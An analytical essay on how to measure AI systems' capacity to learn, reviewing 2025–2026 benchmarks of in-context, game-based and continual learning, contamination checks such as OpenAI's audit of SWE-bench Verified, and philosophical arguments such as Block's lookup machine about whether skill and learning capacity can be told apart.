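### Learning from the prompt

Language models normally keep the same weights while people use them. In-context learning is what a model learns during a conversation from its context, the text it can currently process, and it disappears when that text is cleared. Pretraining resembles the outer loop, because each document is a small task in which the earlier words help predict the later ones. Using the context is the inner loop. The coin argument applies only roughly, since nobody can calculate the optimal prediction for internet text, but in-context learning still depends on the training tasks.

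*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn from material supplied in the prompt. Experts wrote 500 contexts, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an invented drone system, with 1,899 tasks based on them. Much of the content was invented or altered so that models could not have learned it in training. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks. This is strong evidence that the tasks depend on the supplied material, though it doesn't rule out that models had been trained on similar material.

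The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks, and the average was 17.2 per cent. The main results include no human score. Models did worst on tasks where they had to find a law in data or work with a simulated environment, solving about 12 per cent of these on average.

These figures understate how much the models learned. A solution must meet every criterion to pass, and each task has about 17. A model that met each criterion 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 24 per cent of tasks. Some failures also had little to do with learning. GPT-5.1 made formatting errors in 35 per cent of its failed answers, often alongside other mistakes.

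*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that twelve existing methods for managing context brought only limited gains over putting the whole context in the prompt. It also traced 95.5 per cent of the requirements it examined to the task or the context, so models' failures came mostly from not using information they had.

### Learning new games

Learning is easier to observe in games because the player acts and sees the consequences. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose testing systems on all the games people could invent for other people, weighted by how likely people are to create and share them. Legg and Hutter instead average over all computable environments, which gives most of the weight to games that no one would want to play.

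The first sample consisted of simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam. A language model wrote these versions, and people helped refine them. Each of 106 participants played ten games for two minutes each. Seven models played the same games for two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while they chose their next actions. The models could keep notes between decisions.

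The best model reached 8.5 per cent of the human median. The models tested included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and the differences among the top six were not statistically significant. Slow reactions do not seem to explain the gap with humans, because the models did about as badly on games that needed little coordination as on the others. They had most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves.

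The 8.5 per cent is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. A model that scored 30 per cent of the human median on 65 games and the minimum of 1 per cent on the other 35 would have a geometric mean of 9 per cent but an ordinary average of 20 per cent. Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 per cent of games and often reached 10 to 30 per cent of the human score on the rest. Since nobody played a game twice, the score also does not separate learning during the two minutes from skill at the start. All seven models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

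*DiG-bench* (2026) removes the need for vision and quick reactions. Its 70 games consist of short strings of text, and players are not told the rules or the objective. Most games fit into a model's context from start to finish. Each game was solved by at least one person who had not seen it before, though that person may not have been typical. Zeng and colleagues report that the strongest model tested won 71.4 per cent of the games overall, but only 40 per cent on the two hardest of seven levels.

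Zeng and colleagues then ran the newer GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. At maximum effort, it won 19 with a basic harness and all 21 with Schema, their harness for writing and checking a program of the rules. At medium effort, Schema raised wins from 11 to 19 and cut lost lives from 96 to 34. Lost lives are a rough measure of regret, since they count the mistakes a player makes while learning. Results on the private games could be worse.

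People still seem to have an advantage in recovering from setbacks. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) had college students and AI agents play unfamiliar games repeatedly. After an episode with a lower score, people set a new personal best in the next one 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for agents. People also varied their action sequences more from one episode to the next. The best student had a higher top score than any agent tested, including agents using Claude Opus 5. These figures describe either the best student or the best three, so they do not show how a typical student would do. Agents did better when a game required long sequences of actions or exact calculation.

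### Exploring before the test

In all these games, players try to score points while they learn. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates learning from scoring in a benchmark called AutumnBench. A player first explores a small grid world with no goal, reward or time limit, and can restart it at any time. Mistakes during exploration aren't penalized, so there is no regret to measure. The player then takes one of three tests: fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when a rule changes, or bring the grid into a required state.

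The benchmark has 43 worlds and 129 problems. Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five models: o3, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model. They report that humans outperformed all five in every world and on every type of test. The comparison included no newer models.

Warrier and colleagues set the human score on each problem at the 80th percentile of about 20 people's scores, because many participants made little effort. On a pass-or-fail problem, the human score is perfect if just 5 of 20 people passed. Each model had a single attempt. The results therefore show that attentive people can learn these worlds better than the 2025 models did, but they don't measure how far ahead an average person was.

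People restarted every world at least once and often repeated similar actions afterwards, as an experimenter would to check a result. Claude never restarted 31 of the 43 worlds. Some models also kept using a rule they had inferred even after the test contradicted it.

Warrier and colleagues also drew a kind of learning curve for exploration, based on how unpredictable a player's actions were. People had a smaller area under this curve, meaning their actions became focused sooner. This fits with faster learning, but it is weak evidence by itself, because a player who only ever pressed one key would also have a very small area and would learn almost nothing.

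### Learning over a long deployment

A system that works at a job for months should get better at it. In one of the six domains of Continual Learning Bench, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It can send up to 15 queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system learned becomes wrong.

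Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its whole history kept in the context, had the highest normalised gain, at 25.4 per cent. The same model in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code reached 23.9 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. When Sonnet kept a notepad instead of the full history, its gain fell to 18.2 per cent, and GPT-5.4's fell from 20.1 to 7.8 per cent. Asawa and colleagues found that systems often drew false general conclusions from early experience or held on to outdated ones. Experts judged the tasks learnable, but the published ranking has no human score. Each sequence has only tens of problems, which favours keeping the full history, since a longer one would eventually outgrow the context.

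The notepad result also shows that a system can improve with memory and still not be very useful. With the notepad, Sonnet improved a fair amount on its own poor performance without memory. But on a separate scale that compares every system with GPT-5.4 without memory, it scored only 3.5 per cent with the notepad and 22.3 per cent with its full history.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses longer professional assignments, grouped into 120 ladders of five levels. For example, an engineer's ladder begins with comparing two versions of a processor design and ends with writing a notice to customers about its faults. Later levels draw on earlier work, and a system must pass each level to reach the next. The benchmark ranks only AI systems, and the best of 17 combinations of model and harness was Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. With one chance to revise a failed submission after feedback, it passed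 47.7 per cent of levels and finished 23.3 per cent of ladders.

Despite the exam's name, this result provides almost no evidence about learning. A system that learned nothing but had a 75 per cent chance of passing each level it reached would pass 46 per cent of all levels and finish 24 per cent of ladders. Later levels have more criteria, so a steady pass rate could also hide some learning. The exam's designers acknowledge that isolating what systems retain from one ladder to the next would require a matched run with the harness's memory cleared before each ladder.

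Remembering the right facts may not be enough. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses a simulated bank but does not give the agent the bank's policies. Leading models had solved about 25 per cent of its tasks in one attempt, and only about 40 per cent when the relevant documents were in the prompt. An agent whose notes reproduced those documents perfectly would still fail most tasks unless it also learned how to apply them.

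### Whether keeping notes counts as learning

The *Continual Learning Exam* defines learning as an update, in response to experience, to a system's parameters or to whatever it stores outside them. In the exam's experiments the parameters never change, so the systems can learn only through saved notes, skills and other records. Hendrycks and his co-authors were stricter in their definition of AGI, switching off external tools to test long-term memory.

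By that standard, a model with fixed weights learns nothing that lasts, but the model and its harness together learn if experience makes them better at later tasks, just as a business can learn by improving its manuals.

The notes should also help with new cases, so they need to record the rule behind an answer, because the answer alone helps only if the same question comes up again. Zeng and colleagues describe an example from MazeBench, a 3D puzzle world with 256 rooms and 100 gems. GPT-6 Astra, using Schema, learned early on that a player on ice slides until something stops it, and wrote this into its program. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had shortened the model's context at least 20 times, the program used the same rule to plan a 38-step route through a different ice maze, and every step went as predicted.

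In that 36-hour run, the system collected 33 gems. The 50 best human players collected a median of 29 and played for an average of 37 hours. After 20,673 actions, Schema had 30 gems and the same model in OpenAI's Codex had 23. This suggests that the form of the notes matters over long periods. At around 20,000 actions, Schema's program had about 2,000 lines, while a version that kept notes in prose had more than 6,000.

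Notes still differ from the changes that practice makes in a person. The model has to reread them each time, which takes computation, and its ability to learn from the next experience stays the same unless the notes also improve how it learns. Results also depend partly on the harness, which determines what the model can save and when the model sees it again. In the *Continual Learning Exam*, the same six models passed an average of 28 per cent of levels in the Hermes-Agent harness and 17 per cent in OpenClaw.

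## Whether skill and learning capacity can be told apart

Tests that record learning as it happens are still rare. Most published scores come from fixed tasks that a system answers once, and critics argue that such scores do not measure learning capacity at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. A system can master any fixed set of tasks if it has enough built-in knowledge or training data.
2. The score doesn't show how much of either it used.
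3. For commercial models, outsiders know neither the training data nor what the developers did to prepare for the test.
4. Outsiders therefore cannot work out a model's learning capacity from its score.

The first two steps repeat Chollet's point that developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more training data or built-in knowledge. The third step describes current business practice, and a developer could make it false by publishing its training data.

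A high score doesn't guarantee learning capacity, but it could still be evidence of it. Suppose half of all models are good learners, and 80 per cent of the good learners and 40 per cent of the poor ones score above 90 on some test. Two thirds of the models above 90 are then good learners. If heavy preparation raises the proportion of poor learners scoring above 90 to 80 per cent as well, only half of the models above 90 are good learners, and a score above 90 is no longer evidence of learning capacity. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often preparation alone can produce such a score.

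### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who list every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

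Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than somebody else. He concludes that behaviour is intelligent only if the right sort of process produces it. The process need not resemble a human one, and engineers could build a machine with intelligence of its own, for instance by giving it general methods of learning and solving problems.

Block's machine would also seem to learn. If the judge said that a "blick" is a red cup, the machine could use the word correctly ten minutes later, because its list contains that conversation too. So the example counts against every test that records only answers, including tests of learning. A criticism of fixed tasks in particular has to start with a more modest claim, about systems that people could build.

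Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences an hour. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a logically possible machine is enough to refute a definition of intelligence. That is true, but an evaluator of real systems can rule the machine out. Block also suggests that a smaller store of conversations plus some tricks might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and stops paying attention.

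*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, reveals this. If so, a good enough examiner could tell that the machine lacks intelligence without looking inside it.

### An expert who cannot learn and a learner who knows nothing

Two more ordinary cases separate skill from learning capacity more clearly. One is an experienced tax adviser who can no longer form new memories, and the other is a newcomer who knows no tax law but learns very fast. Both take an exam on existing law. They then attend a week's course on a tax unlike any before it and take an exam on that tax without notes.

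| | Existing law | New tax |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 95% | 10% |
| Newcomer | 5% | 75% |

The two exams rank them in opposite orders, so skill and learning capacity are different properties. People with severe amnesia are fairly similar to the adviser, although many can still learn some movements through practice. Such cases are unusual, and most advisers became skilled by learning. A table of extreme cases does not show how often one property is high while the other is low.

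A language model with fixed weights resembles the adviser, except that it can still learn from its prompt. The adviser might also do well on the second exam if allowed to consult the new law.

### Skill too broad to store

One objection to the critics' argument is that a system that can handle almost any request must work out its answers, because a list of them all, like Block's, would be too large to store.

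This is right, but working out an answer is not the same as learning. There are more than 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and a simple calculator program can add any of them without storing any sums, yet it never improves. The objection is stronger when the tasks differ widely. Addition needs only one routine, but a system that drafts contracts, finds faults in programs and explains jokes would need a great many. The more varied the tasks, the less plausible it is that somebody prepared a separate routine for each, especially if nobody foresaw the tasks.

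The number of tasks matters more here than the number of questions. Dhar and colleagues argue that if evaluators test a model on *n* tasks with *m* questions each, the error in its estimated average over all tasks shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nm*). But their final formula omits a term in their derivation that shrinks only as 1/√*n*. More questions per task don't reduce that term, so even a million questions on each of ten tasks would leave a lot of doubt about how the model would do on an eleventh.

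### Judging machines as people judge one another

People also infer one another's intelligence from performance, without inspecting brains or asking for a list of every book someone has read. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego relied on this parallel in *Nature* in 2026, when they argued that current language models already have general intelligence.

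Johnson explains in an article for their university that they look for increasingly demanding evidence instead of one decisive test. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 study at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of Turing tests. The second tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The four hold that the leading models have reached the first two tiers. The third tier is revolutionary discoveries, which they don't require of machines because few people ever make them.

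They also argue that general intelligence need not be free of error, master every task or work as a brain does. They say it doesn't need a body either, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They regard speed and efficiency as possible results of general intelligence rather than part of what it is.

The parallel between people and models is weakest in how much preparation each has had. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours every day for 70 years would cover about 3.7 billion words. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 3,000 times as much text. An excellent exam result is therefore much better evidence of efficient learning in a person than in a model.

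This doesn't refute the four researchers, because they never claimed that models learn efficiently. They can accept that skill and learning capacity are separate and still say that broad, deep skill is enough for general intelligence. Their disagreement with Chollet is then largely about what "general intelligence" should mean. Their definition is a reasonable account of how people use the term, but it doesn't help predict how a model will handle a job that does not yet exist.

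### Learning capacity as a product of training

Another objection is that skill and learning capacity have a common cause. Pretraining gives a model both its knowledge and its ability to learn from its prompt, so models with higher benchmark scores should tend to be better learners.

This is probably true as a general tendency, but it is less reliable for individual models, because a developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on similar tasks without making it a better learner. Exam results can also be a poor guide to particular kinds of learning. For example, the leading models of March 2026 had excellent exam scores but did very badly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

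### Traces of memorised answers

Evaluators can test part of the critics' argument by checking for contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. One method is to write new questions that match a benchmark's public ones in difficulty. If a model scores 90 per cent on the public questions and 80 per cent on the new ones, memorization probably explains the gap.

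In 2024 researchers at Scale AI made GSM1k, a new set of questions modelled on GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models did clearly worse on the new questions than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of the time showed little sign of having memorised the old ones. Also in 2024, researchers at Apple made GSM-Symbolic by changing the names and numbers in GSM8K questions, and found that scores fell even when only the numbers changed. School arithmetic is now far too easy to separate the best models, and more recent evidence comes from harder tasks such as programming.

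The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 public Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 candidate tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. By early 2026, OpenAI no longer trusted the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faults.

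One problem was in the tests. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 tasks. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution fails if it uses another name. A system that solved every task except the flawed ones would score 83.6 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

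The other fault was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

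OpenAI then looked for contamination systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and correct fix for each task, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. A judge model checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix for one task when given only the task's identification code.

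This is strong evidence that the models, including OpenAI's own, had seen some of the solutions. It is weaker evidence of how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples without saying how many of the 500 tasks the models recalled. The models may also have learned the fixes from the public projects rather than from the benchmark. Remembering the later fix is an unfair advantage in a task that asks for a fix to old code, even though a good programmer would also know Django's history. The method can also miss contamination, since a model may benefit from a solution it cannot recite.

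OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same method found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But the leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark as well. We can't tell from the rise alone how much came from better programming and how much from practice on tasks of this kind.

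### Tasks newer than the training data

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a question written after its training data ended. Evaluators can therefore restrict a test to tasks dated after this training cutoff, or compare results on tasks from before and after it. If a model solves 60 per cent of contest problems from just before its cutoff and 35 per cent of those from just after, while models with other cutoffs show no such drop between the same two sets, it has probably memorised some of the earlier problems.

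The method depends on developers reporting the training cutoff correctly, and each new model needs newer tasks. A model can't have memorized the answer to a task written after its cutoff, but it may have trained on similar tasks that use the same trick. The hidden ARC puzzles have the same problem.

### Problems without known answers

Developers can't give a model the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, turns 68 unproved conjectures into a benchmark. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose them in August 2026 from 652 that were still open, preferring the most interesting and difficult. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof.

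Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computation, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

A difference of two problems could easily be luck, but Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, often with a larger budget. Astra solved one of the two problems in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, so it could solve them reliably. It solved three more problems at least once. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, including all the failed attempts.

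By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). No model that Epoch AI had tested by then had a published cutoff later than June, which was before any of the solutions existed. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out the problems solved before their cutoff. If it drops all 17, the remaining 51 will be harder on average because nobody has solved them, so a model's score on them will not be comparable with Astra's original 2 out of 68.

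Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls earlier AI successes in research mathematics an "existence proof" that AI can make important contributions to the field. Those successes also refute a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" objection, which holds that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks were right to resist that version.

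The failures are harder to interpret, because mathematicians had not solved these problems either and writing proofs in Lean adds a great deal of work. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points, its proof was 18 pages long, while a later version in Lean was 1.2 million lines.

Solving an open problem is good evidence of developer-aware generalisation, because neither the system nor its developers had seen the solution, but it doesn't measure learning directly. Astra started each problem with an enormous knowledge of mathematics and may have been trained on many similar ones. The benchmark doesn't test whether solving one problem makes the system better at the next.

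### Speed of adaptation or breadth of performance

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, propose a goal based on learning in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want systems that can adapt to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills, because they argue that testing skills one by one is hopeless when there is no end to the skills one could test.

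Goldfeder and colleagues' definition is close to Chollet's, but they object to his use of humans as the benchmark and to calling human intelligence general. They say Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary programs beat him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little of each and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

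A system may adapt quickly because it was already prepared for a task, so testers would still have to make sure that the tasks were new to it. They would also have to decide which tasks are useful, which Goldfeder and colleagues leave to others. Goldfeder and colleagues also reject human benchmarks, but testers cannot tell whether a system outperforms humans without measuring humans.

Dhar and colleagues would instead stop asking about intelligence. They define a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn at random from some distribution of tasks. This definition doesn't require a permanent list of important tasks or a hidden capacity that explains success. In their example, a robot designed for handball and badminton fails at polo, while a robot designed for all three games does well at all of them. But the second robot's engineer knew it would play polo. The example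 shows the value of preparing for more tasks, but it doesn't test how the second robot would handle a task its engineer didn't expect.

They also propose a second measure of generality, based on how success falls as tasks get harder. If *ψ*(*h*) is the success rate at difficulty *h*, and *h̄* is the average difficulty weighted by that rate, then

*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

and generality is 1/*S*. A system gets a high value if it reliably solves tasks up to some difficulty and then fails quickly. But suppose one system solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves everything up to difficulty 10. *S* is 0.29 for the first and 9.1 for the second, so the weaker system has about 32 times the generality. The measure describes how regular a system's failures are, and it is misleading unless evaluators also report how difficult the tasks are that the system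 can solve.

For many buyers, expected performance is still the right thing to measure. A company that wants software to sort its invoices has no reason to care whether the software learned the job from ten examples or ten million. But average performance predicts future results only if future tasks come from the same distribution, and Dhar and colleagues themselves emphasise that real tasks change over time. If the company's suppliers often change their invoices, it should also give each candidate system an unfamiliar format and count the mistakes it makes before it gets the new invoices right.
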